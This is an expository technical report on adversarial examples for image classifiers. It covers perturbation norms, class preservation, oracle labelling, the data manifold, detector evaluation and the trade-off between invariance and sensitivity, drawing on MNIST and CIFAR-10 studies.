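# Off-manifold adversarial images, preservation of the true class, and detectors that check semantic consistency

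## What an adversarial image is supposed to keep unchanged

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered or created so that an image classifier mislabels it. Image classifiers, which today are nearly always neural networks, use an image's pixel values to compute a probability for each label on a fixed list, then output the label with the highest probability. In the textbook example, an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda that the classifier had labeled correctly. The classifier then outputs a different label, although anyone looking at the altered image still sees a panda.

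The idea is older than modern neural networks. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) traces it to a 1988 paper and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently showed how to compute such inputs using gradients, which indicate which small changes to the input push the classifier's output furthest in the desired direction.

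An adversarial attack must change the classifier's prediction without changing the image's content. Running the classifier shows whether the prediction changed, but there is no equally simple test for whether the content stayed the same, so most of the literature limits how much the attacker may change the image.

### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. Researchers measure its size with a norm, which turns the list of changes into one number. For example, an image might have four pixels with brightness values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If an attacker changes these to 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the perturbation is 0, +0.3, −0.4 and 0.

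- L0 counts the pixels that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but papers treat it as one.)
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4.

A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. The three norms allow quite different changes to an image. In a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 lets the attacker shift all 784 pixels by 0.3, which gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 8.4. An L0 budget of 20 limits the attacker to 20 pixels but lets each one change from black to white.

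In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that the right norm and budget depend on the task, and that the change doesn't always need to be small. Someone disguising a malicious program, for example, can rewrite as much of it as they like if it still does its damage. For images, too, requiring a small change is a stand-in for requiring that the true class stay the same.

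### Two definitions and the assumption between them

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formalises the broad definition of an adversarial example. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer on image x, and let O(x) be the true class, the label that an ideal labeller would give the image as it now stands. An adversarial example is any image x′ that an attacker has made so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′). The change can be any size, and the attacker need not start from an original image.

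It is also hard to use, because every check needs the true class of a new image, which generally means asking people. So researchers instead start from a natural image x that the classifier gets right and count x′ as adversarial if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A computer can check both conditions, millions of times if needed.

The substitute matches the broad definition only if O(x′) = O(x) for every image within the budget. Carlini and colleagues explicitly state that the usual definition is motivated by the assumption that small changes do not alter the true class. This assumption depends on how people judge images, and no norm guarantees it. For instance, Tramèr and colleagues show an image of a "3" that becomes a "5" when 20 pixels are changed.

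Once the assumption can fail, there are four possible outcomes. Suppose that the original is a "3" and the classifier says so.

| True class after the change | Classifier's answer after the change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | No failure |
| 3 | 5 | Sensitivity adversarial example: the answer moved and should not have |
| 5 | 3 | Invariance adversarial example: the answer should have moved and did not |
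| 5 | 5 | The classifier is right, yet the usual definition counts a successful attack |

In the bottom row, the attack changes the image into a different digit. The usual definition counts this as a successful attack, even though the classifier labels the new digit correctly.

Some definitions therefore explicitly require that the true class stay the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, requires that x′ be close to x, that both belong to the same true class, and that the classifier label x correctly and x′ incorrectly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires an unchanged true label, and it does not count images outside the classifier's input domain as adversarial, since the classifier isn't required to label them. How much this excludes depends on how the domain is defined. This report calls the shared condition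 class preservation; papers also call it label invariance or class invariance. Including it in a definition makes clear what an attack must achieve, but someone still has to check whether a given image meets it.

### Who decides the true class

These definitions call the ideal labeller the oracle. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes it as a noise-free process that produces the correct labels for a particular task, and notes that for images it is often a group of human annotators.

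An oracle needs an answer for images that nobody could label, so Tramèr and colleagues let it return "garbage" instead of a class. The textbook does the same in an example with two classes, panda and wombat. A photograph of a panda is labeled panda, and an image of pure noise, which shows neither animal, is labeled "nonrelevant". The panda photograph with noise added is, strictly speaking, no longer a photograph of anything, but people would still call it a panda, so its true class is panda. Class preservation can thus fail either because the image comes to show something else or because it stops showing anything.

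Human labellers can disagree about an image's class. Tramèr and colleagues approximated the oracle with a panel of people, and counted the class as changed only if more than 70% of them agreed on a new label. A stricter or looser cut-off would give a different count from the same images. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, uses the full distribution of labels that annotators give an image. It also warns that when an image has more than one valid label, an attack can be counted as successful for merely switching the classifier from one valid label to another.

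In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow held that human labels may be the best available approximation to correct behaviour in object recognition, but that the standard is correctness itself, not human agreement, even when it is unanimous. The distinction matters for images such as medical scans, where an untrained panel could agree and be wrong. It matters little for digits and pandas, where what people see serves as the working standard for the true class.

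### The data manifold

Most possible images look like static. A program that picked all 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image at random would almost never produce a digit. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all pixel combinations, and researchers usually assume that they lie on or near a smooth, low-dimensional set called the data manifold.

"Low-dimensional" means that a few numbers are enough to specify an image's position on the set. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset that has this property by construction. To make each image, a program took a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated it. Anyone who knows the letter, the font and the few transformation settings can reproduce all 784 pixels. Nobody knows the manifold for real photographs, so researchers have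 to approximate it.

An image is on-manifold if it belongs to the set of natural images, and off-manifold if it lies a measurable distance from that set. Handwritten digits are an easy case because certain background pixels have the same value in every natural image, so even a faint change to those pixels moves an image off the manifold.

The textbook gives a construction that explains why an attacker might want to move an image off the manifold. In a two-pixel version, each image is described by two numbers, a and b. Every natural image has b = 0, and its true class is the sign of a. A classifier that uses the sign of 0.1a + b therefore makes no mistakes on natural images. But if an attacker moves the image (1, 0) to (1, −0.2), the sum becomes 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the classifier's answer changes to negative while the true class stays positive. The error comes entirely from changing b, which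 is zero in all natural images, so no test on natural images would have revealed it.

An off-manifold image can still have a true class. Tramèr and colleagues explicitly allow for images that people agree on how to label but that would never turn up in the data, such as the noisy panda. Stutz and colleagues caution that a change along the manifold can move an image from one class to another. Images of "5" and "6", for example, both lie on the manifold of digits.

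### Models that generate images

Nobody can write down the manifold of natural images, so researchers train a generative model on natural images and treat its outputs as an approximation. Four kinds of generative model recur in this literature.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt image and the original.

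In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder returns a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training also keeps these distributions close to a simple reference distribution, usually a bell curve, so that decoding a random code from the reference produces a plausible image.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. A plain GAN has no encoder, so finding the code of a particular photograph requires a search.

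A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

All four give an attacker an alternative to editing pixels. In a latent perturbation, the attacker changes the code and the decoder turns it back into an image, as Stutz and colleagues did with hybrids of a VAE and a GAN. A small change to the code may alter a great many pixels, for example by thickening a pen stroke, so a pixel budget no longer describes what the attacker did. Images free of any such budget are called unrestricted adversarial examples. Because the changes to these images need not be small, the definitions can't assume they are harmless and rely on human judgment instead. An informal list of properties that *SCOOTER* takes from earlier work requires that a human annotator give the original and the altered image exactly the same label.

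### Scoring a detector

A defender who cannot make the classifier reliable may put a detector in front of it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard arrangement in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. The detector inspects each image, and the system either returns the classifier's answer or refuses the image, for instance by passing it to a human reviewer.

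Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of successful adversarial images that it rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it rejects. The two must be read together, because a detector that rejects every image scores 100% on both. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one of their detectors caught at least 99% of the attacks at one budget but also rejected 93.6% of the clean images. Retraining the classifier on adversarial images lowered the false-positive rate to 32.2%.

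To compare detectors fairly, researchers fix the false-positive rate and measure the true-positive rate. Most detectors compute a score and flag an image whose score exceeds a threshold, so choosing the threshold sets the false-positive rate. This requires only clean images. In *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), a defender who wants a false-positive rate of 5% and has 999 clean images sorts their scores from low to high and uses the 950th as the threshold. The chosen rate can greatly affect the results. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) reports that under one attack, a detector called DLA gave a robust accuracy of 0% at a false-positive rate of 5% and 28.2% at a rate of 50%. Some papers instead count clean images as the positives. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), for example, a "99% true-positive rate" means that the system refuses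 at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

The true-positive rate has the same weakness as the usual definition: it ignores whether the perturbation changed the true class. Zhang and colleagues count an adversarial image as successful when it changes the classifier's prediction within the perturbation budget. If the true class changed too, the classifier may have labelled the image correctly, but rejecting it still counts as a true positive for the detector.

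A score also depends on what the attacker knew. An attack that ignores the detector searches only for an image that the classifier gets wrong. *FADER* (2020) explains that this search may well end in a region that the detector rejects, because nothing steers the search away from it. A detector-aware attack, which most papers call adaptive, searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. In practice, the attacker adds the detector's score to the quantity that the search optimises.

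Carlini and colleagues regard tests against attackers who ignore the defence as a bare minimum that reveals almost nothing about how the defence would perform against later attacks. NIST cites work that supports this view, in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods. A detector's true-positive rate against an attack that ignores it is best treated as an upper limit on its rate against an attacker who has studied it.

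### Three separate questions

Any altered image raises three separate questions: whether it left the manifold, whether its true class changed, and whether the detector flagged it. Answering the first requires a distance from some model of natural data, the second requires labels from people, and the third requires the detector's output at a stated false-positive rate.

Whether an image is off the manifold and whether it has kept its true class are separate questions. A panda image with adversarial noise is off the manifold but still shows a panda. A "5" altered along the manifold until it reads as a "6" has changed class without leaving the manifold. Pure static is off the manifold and has no class. An off-manifold detector, which flags images far from a learned model of natural data, can justifiably reject the noisy panda even if the classifier labels it correctly. A semantic-consistency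 detector of the kind that compares an image's content with the predicted label can justifiably reject it only if the classifier labels it as something other than a panda.

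## Why a small perturbation can change the true class

The 20-pixel change that turned a "3" into a "5" lay within the budgets that papers on robustness typically report for images of digits. Tramèr and colleagues used this example to argue that any choice of budget either allows such cases or causes a different failure. They support this with a geometric argument about distances between images and an experiment in which people relabelled altered digits.

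### How far away the next class lies

For an image x with true class y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} },

where Δ is the perturbation and ⊥ is the oracle's "garbage" answer. This is the distance from x to the nearest image that people would assign to a different class. Changes that merely make x unreadable don't count. For the "3" above, ε* is at most 20 in the L0 norm.

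Each image has its own ε*, the size of the smallest change that turns it into another digit. If the perturbation budget is below ε*, no allowed change can alter the true digit, so invariance adversarial examples exist only outside the budget. Once the budget exceeds ε*, some allowed changes alter the true digit and others don't, so a classifier can be wrong either by changing its answer or by keeping it.

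An invariance adversarial example must satisfy two further conditions. Its new true class must be a real class, because an unreadable scribble has no correct label for the classifier to get wrong. The change must also fit within the perturbation budget. Without that limit, an attacker could replace an "8" with any ordinary image of another digit that the classifier misreads as an "8", and the attack would only find errors that the classifier already makes.

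### Either too sensitive or too invariant

A distance is aligned with the oracle if, from any starting image, every image of the same class is nearer than every image of a different class. Pixel norms fail this condition badly. Sliding a handwritten "3" two pixels to the right leaves it a "3" but changes far more than 20 pixels, because the edges of its strokes fall on different pixels.

Suppose a "5" lies 20 pixels away from the original "3" and the shifted "3" lies 60 pixels away. A defender wants the classifier to give the same answer for every image within some budget around the original.

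- With a budget of 15 pixels, the shifted "3" lies outside the protected region. Nothing in the training stops the classifier from mislabelling it, in which case the classifier is too sensitive to a meaningless change.
- With a budget of 60 pixels, the protected region includes the shifted "3" but also the "5". A classifier that meets the requirement answers "3" for both, so it is too invariant.

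No number in between helps, because any budget large enough to reach the shifted "3" has already passed the "5".

If the budget is too large, a classifier whose answer is constant throughout the region must mislabel the "5". With too small a budget, the classifier may mislabel the shifted "3", though it could also happen to get it right. A defender therefore can't make a classifier get every image right just by enforcing constant answers within a fixed distance. In the extreme case, a classifier that answers "3" to everything is useless, yet it has no sensitivity adversarial examples because no perturbation can change its answer.

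Using a single budget for a whole dataset makes the problem worse, because ε* varies from image to image and the same budget can be too small for some images and too large for others. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared high-contrast and low-contrast photographs under the same attacks. At large budgets, the high-contrast photographs still showed the same object, while the low-contrast ones had begun to show something else.

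A single flaw in a classifier can cause both failures. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. It computes the point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is still almost always right on random test points.

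An attacker can shift some of the length of a point on the outer sphere into the ten omitted coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the length that the classifier computes shrinks until its answer changes to "inner". This is a sensitivity failure. The attacker can also lengthen a point on the inner sphere only in the omitted coordinates. If those start at zero, adding a length of 0.83 there brings the total to √(1² + 0.83²) ≈ 1.3, which puts the point on the outer sphere. The computed length is still 1, so the answer is still "inner", which is an invariance failure. Sensitivity attacks work only on the outer sphere here and invariance attacks only on the inner one, so a tester who tried only one kind would miss the failures on the other sphere.

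### Why a better distance is hard to find

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with the oracle, which could replace pixel norms, is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

Suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits and picks one example image of each digit. They classify a new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. If the new image is a "7", alignment means that every "7" is nearer to it than any image of another digit, so the nearest example is the "7" and the label is correct. The same reasoning applies to every image of a digit, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake.

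Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance. The distance between two images is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't, so images of the same class are always nearer to each other than images of different classes.

Anyone who could define a perfectly aligned distance would thus already have solved the classification task. The proof doesn't rule out distances that match human judgment more often than pixel norms do, and one of the defences discussed below uses such a distance. But researchers who adopt one still have to check it against people's labels before relying on it to preserve the class, as does an attacker who measures distance between latent codes instead of pixels.

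### Invariant perturbations and invariant models

Researchers use "invariance" in one sense for perturbations and in another for models. A perturbation is label-invariant, or class-preserving, if it leaves the true class unchanged, which can be checked without a classifier. A model is excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the true class changes. A sensitivity attack needs a label-invariant perturbation, whereas an excessively invariant model fails on perturbations that change the true class.

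Addepalli and colleagues avoid the confusion by sorting the images within a perturbation budget without reference to any model. The oracle-invariant set contains the images that keep their true class, and the oracle-sensitive set contains the rest. On an oracle-sensitive image, a classifier's changed answer is correct if it matches the new true class.

Classifiers can be excessively invariant even without training to resist attacks. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) using an invertible network, which can be run backwards to recover the image exactly. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the network computes as many numbers as the image has pixel values, but only the first 1,000 determine the class probabilities.

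They then combined the first 1,000 numbers the network computed for one photograph with the remaining numbers for another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network assigned them exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. They found the same failure in ResNet-152, a conventional network, by using gradients to search for such images.

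Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this largely to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which trains a network to use enough evidence to predict the label but not to use the rest. To test this, they added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position revealed the class. Conventionally trained networks made no training errors. When the pixel was left out at test time, a standard network misclassified 73.8% of the digits and an invertible one 57.1%, although the digits were still legible. A modified objective that penalises class information in the ignored numbers reduced the invertible network's error to 34.7%.

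These experiments set no limit on how much an image changes, so they provide no evidence about small perturbations. That evidence comes from handwritten digits.

### What people saw in the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues ran an automated search for small perturbations that change the true class of images in MNIST, the standard collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits.

1. Take a test image, for example an "8", and gather all training images of other digits.
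2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize these by limited amounts that should leave their class unchanged, and keep the version closest to the "8". Suppose it is a "3".
3. For the L0 norm, mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half of the brightness range, and group them into connected-looking regions.
4. Copy different combinations of these regions onto the "8". A GAN that scores how plausible an image is as a given digit helps to pick a combination that yields a "3" with few changed pixels.

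For the L-infinity norm, the search skips the last two steps and moves every pixel of the original towards the target image as far as the budget allows. Neither version uses the classifier under attack. The successful L0 images had a median of 25 changed pixels out of 784.

The researchers made 100 images with each automated attack. One researcher also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the perturbation budget. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and the researchers used their 70% agreement rule to decide which attacks had succeeded.

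| Attack | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered digits) | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, hand-made | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, hand-made | 88% |

The labellers agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digit images, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two. For the L0 attack, the paper also reports that 34 images kept their old label and 18 had no consensus. With the 55 successes, these add up to 107 images, not 100, so only the headline figure is usable.

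Most MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1), which helps explain why a perturbation budget of 0.4 is so much more damaging than 0.3. With 0.3, an attacker can fade an unwanted stroke from 1 to 0.7 and raise a new one from 0 to 0.3, so the old stroke remains much brighter. With 0.4, the two strokes end up at 0.6 and 0.4, and a reader can easily take the new one for part of the digit.

These percentages measure how often a deliberate search for class changes succeeds, not how often an ordinary sensitivity attack, which searches only for a wrong answer, changes the true class by accident. They do show that a budget of 0.3 or 0.4, both of which papers had been using, can't guarantee class preservation on MNIST.

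### How robust models labelled them

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. The table compares each model's accuracy under a sensitivity attack, scored against the original labels, with how often it agreed with people on the relabelled digits.

| Model | Accuracy under sensitivity attack, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Accuracy under sensitivity attack, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
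|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Network trained on attacks at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

Binary-ABS is a defence that reduces images to pure black and white. Jacobsen and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper why this makes it both robust and excessively invariant. Rounding each pixel at 0.5 removes nearly every perturbation smaller than that, including those that change the true class. A stroke faded to 0.6 becomes white again and a new stroke at 0.4 becomes black, so the classifier receives the original digit.

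The figures at 0.3 come from about 21 images, so each image changes them by nearly five percentage points. The undefended network also did poorly, disagreeing with people on two thirds of these images. Still, every defended model did worse than the undefended one at both L-infinity budgets and on the L0 images. On the L0 images, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for the defended models. Some of these comparisons test a model outside the budget or norm it was designed for, so they show a side effect of the defence rather than a way to break it.

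In a more controlled comparison, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks, varying only the L-infinity budget of the training attacks, from 0 to 0.4. As the budget rose, the networks resisted sensitivity attacks better but agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. The loss of agreement also extended to larger perturbations than the protection did. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under sensitivity attacks at 0.3, yet it did worse than the undefended network on relabelled digits at 0.3 and above.

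A certified defence from 2019 comes with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, the classifier gives the original, correct label under every L-infinity perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, the classifier returned the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, it matched people's on 12%. A classifier that never changed its answer would have scored about the same, since people had relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

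The proof is correct. It guarantees the original label, and for these images the original label is no longer the right answer.

### Beyond handwritten digits

MNIST was a deliberate but limited choice. In 2020 it was the only image dataset on which researchers had made models robust to perturbations of any real size, so it was the only one that could clearly show the drawbacks of robustness. It also suits the attack unusually well because its digits are centred, nearly black and white, and similar enough for pixel-by-pixel comparison to make sense, which it seldom does for photographs.

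Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this for photographs but did not run a human study on them. They pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and a strawberry over a hermit crab, with a norm of 22. Then they added random noise of the same L2 norm to the original photographs. The noise is imperceptible, while the fruit replaces the labeled object. A classifier whose output stays constant for all changes up to that norm would keep the original label after the fruit is added, so a classifier that recognizes the fruit cannot have that guarantee against the noise. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

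They also cite earlier results on photographs in the L-infinity norm, where perturbation limits are usually given in steps of 1/255, the smallest brightness difference in a standard image file. In one, a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. In another, perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports human data on natural images. Raters chose the category that best described each altered image. Perturbations computed from ordinary artificial neural networks (ANNs) hardly changed their choices. Perturbations computed from networks trained to resist attacks of L2 norm 3 had a much larger effect, and at a norm of 30, about 90% of the raters' answers no longer matched the starting category. A norm of 30 is ten times the attack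 size used in training but still well below the typical distance between two natural images.

The direction of a perturbation matters as much as its size, and it depends partly on the model under attack. An attacker who follows the gradients of an undefended network tends to find patterns that mean nothing to people. Those patterns no longer work against a robust network, whose gradients lead towards changes that people notice. Addepalli and colleagues also found that large perturbations computed from robust models on CIFAR-10 tended to look like the target class. An attack that preserves the true class on an undefended model may therefore change it on a defended one.

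The geometry of high-dimensional spaces gives a more general reason to expect that a small perturbation can change an image's class. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) proved that, for any classifier of n-by-n images, small perturbations can change the labels of all but a tiny fraction of the images in every class but one. In the L2 norm, "small" means growing no faster than √n, whereas the largest possible distance between two images grows in proportion to n.

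The theorem applies to any rule that assigns labels to images, including the oracle, and Dai and Gifford discuss what it implies for human vision. But it doesn't show that an ordinary photograph of a cat is close to one of a dog. It applies to the set of all possible images, most of which look like static, and the new label could be "garbage". The theorem is a reason to doubt that any oracle is robust everywhere, but it doesn't establish how close the images people take are to the nearest other class.

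### Why good test scores hide the problem

The robust MNIST models all scored 99% on unaltered digits, even though they ignore some differences that define the classes. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how people assemble datasets. A model can fit the training data with constant answers out to a budget ε as long as no two training images of different classes lie within ε of each other. MNIST contains centred, straightened digits and no hybrids of two classes, so few of its images would expose excessive invariance.

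The model must also have a feature to base its predictions on. The researchers call a feature overly robust if it predicts the label in the dataset and withstands large perturbations but doesn't define the class. Their example is the number of bright pixels in a digit. A person could draw an "8" with thick or thin strokes, so this number should be a poor predictor of the class. In MNIST, however, it predicts an "8" fairly well, and an L-infinity perturbation of 0.4 has little effect on it.

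They make this precise with an artificial task, simplified here to two features. The true class is the sign of x₁, which is always +1/2 or −1/2, while x₂ is always +1 or −1. In general, x₂ is almost unrelated to the class, but the cleaned-up dataset contains mostly examples in which the two signs agree. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is therefore nearly always right on the dataset, and no L-infinity perturbation of 0.99 can change its answer. By the usual measure, it is extremely robust. Yet a perturbation just over 1/2 can flip the sign of x₁, and therefore the true class, so an attacker with a budget of 0.99 can make this classifier wrong every time.

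If designers know that a property shouldn't matter, they may partly fix the problem by varying it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues did this with small rotations and shifts of MNIST digits. The resulting models' labels matched people's more often on the relabelled images, though models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Training on images that keep their old labels

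Adversarial training, the standard defence, assumes that perturbing a training image does not change its true class. At each step, an algorithm perturbs the training images to make the current model misclassify them, then trains the model to give the perturbed images their original labels. If a perturbation has changed an image's true class, the model learns a wrong label.

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) treat this as label noise, or wrong labels in a training set. They give each image a probability for each label, rather than a single true class, to reflect how ambiguous the image is. A perturbation can therefore add label noise without turning the image cleanly into something else. If a perturbation makes a clear frog look 10% likely to be something else, training on many such images labelled "frog" is like training on a set in which about 10% of the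 labels are wrong.

They prove a lower bound on this noise for perturbations computed from an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities. Apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows, the share of wrong labels is at least

(ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σₘ/L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M.

Here ε is the budget, and q is the average probability of the correct label in the clean data, so 1 − q measures how ambiguous those data are. L limits how quickly the label probability can change from one image to the next, and σₘ and σ_M describe the curvature of that change. At small budgets, the bound grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the data. It guarantees nothing for unambiguous data, where 1 − q is zero, or for large budgets, where the squared term dominates.

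The experimental evidence is indirect. In adversarial training, a model's accuracy on attacked test images often rises and then falls as training continues, which is called robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept the old labels, and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfit when the perturbation budget was 16/255, but it did not overfit when the images were perturbed with random noise at a budget of 80/255. This fits the idea that the damage comes from meaningful changes to the images rather than from noise itself.

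They then blended each old label with softened predictions from an adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack at the end of training rose from 41.4% to 48.8%, and the drop from its earlier peak shrank from 5.9 points to 0.3. Similar drops on two other datasets nearly vanished. Better labels would explain these gains, but so might the softening, which could reduce overfitting even if every original label were right. Nobody asked people to label the perturbed images, so the experiment doesn't measure how many had changed class.

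Addepalli and colleagues studied larger budgets on the same dataset. At 8/255, they consider the perturbations imperceptible and the true class unchanged. At 32/255, many images clearly change class. At 16/255, some images look partly like another class and others look untouched, so training the model to give every image within the budget its old label creates conflicting objectives. In one of their examples, an image of a frog looks partly like a deer, but its training label is still "frog". When they raised the budget of standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on clean images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%.

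This is compatible with the claim of label noise at 8/255 because the two groups measure different things. Dong and colleagues count a slight increase in an image's ambiguity as noise, even if everyone would still choose the same label for it.

Addepalli and colleagues propose a remedy, oracle-aligned adversarial training, that treats the two kinds of image differently. Training proceeds as usual until the perturbation budget reaches three quarters of its maximum, then alternates between two steps.

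- In one step, the attack must keep the image perceptually similar to the original. It measures similarity with LPIPS, a learned distance between images that matches human judgments better than pixel norms do. The model learns to treat the perturbed image like the original.
- In the other step, the attack has no such restriction and may make the image resemble another class. The model then learns a mixture of its own predictions for the clean image and for a strongly perturbed version, so that its answer can move partway towards the new class.

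On CIFAR-10, with a large network, the method scored 58.0% under a strong attack at 8/255, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier method tested. At 16/255, under attacks described in the paper as class-preserving, it scored 35.3%, compared with 30.9%. Accuracy on clean images was practically the same. The improvement is modest, and "oracle-aligned" describes an aim, because the method uses the model's own predictions in place of the oracle's. Labelling images during training would cost too much.

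Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained models using labels from people. They made 500 altered MNIST digits with the search method of Tramèr and colleagues, asked ten people to label them, and took the most common label for each digit as its true class. They tested the models on the hand-made digits from the 2020 study.

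| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under sensitivity attack | Agreement with people on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once, with people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

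Training with labels assigned by the algorithm ruined both kinds of robustness, and Rauter and colleagues conclude that the algorithm often gets the class wrong. When people assigned the labels, training on both kinds of image at once gave the best compromise. The resulting model had the highest overall accuracy of those compared when invariance examples made up between 43% and 90% of the attacks. Outside that range, a model specialised for one kind of attack did better.

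None of these training methods raised agreement with people above the 80% that the standard model achieved with no defence. The study used one small network, one dataset and 500 altered digits, and its results fluctuated a good deal during training. It supports the view that the two failures trade off against each other, but it doesn't show how much that trade-off could weaken with more human labels.

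### Recent work with an exact class condition

Several theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 include class preservation in their mathematical formulations. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) separates consistent perturbations, which leave the score behind the true label exactly unchanged, from inconsistent ones. The usual robust error counts both, so it is an upper bound on the error from class-preserving attacks. The error from consistent perturbations alone is a lower bound, because a perturbation may shift the score a little without changing the true label. For example, if the true class is positive whenever the score exceeds zero, a change from 3 to 2 preserves the class but isn't consistent.

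*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) uses a simpler setting, in which the correct output is a number proportional to the input's coordinate along one direction. A perturbation preserves the correct output exactly when it is perpendicular to that direction. A model's adversarial sensitivity is the largest change in its output that a perpendicular perturbation of a given size can cause. Changes in the correct output therefore cannot inflate this measure. The definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* also requires an unchanged true label, so the oracle itself can have no adversarial perturbations.

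In the two linear models, the oracle is a formula, so the condition can be stated exactly. Researchers who work with photographs have no such formula and must still ask people. This takes a lot of work even for one classifier. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group each labelled all 2,629 attacked images that had fooled a CIFAR-10 model, plus the clean version of each. Without the clean versions, nobody could tell whether the attack changed what people see or the original was already hard to recognise.

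## What it means to leave the data manifold

Natural images do not vary in most of the directions in which pixel values can change. The off-manifold hypothesis is that attacks mainly move images in these directions, which would explain why classifiers fail on images that look unchanged to people. To test it, researchers need to measure how far an image lies from the manifold.

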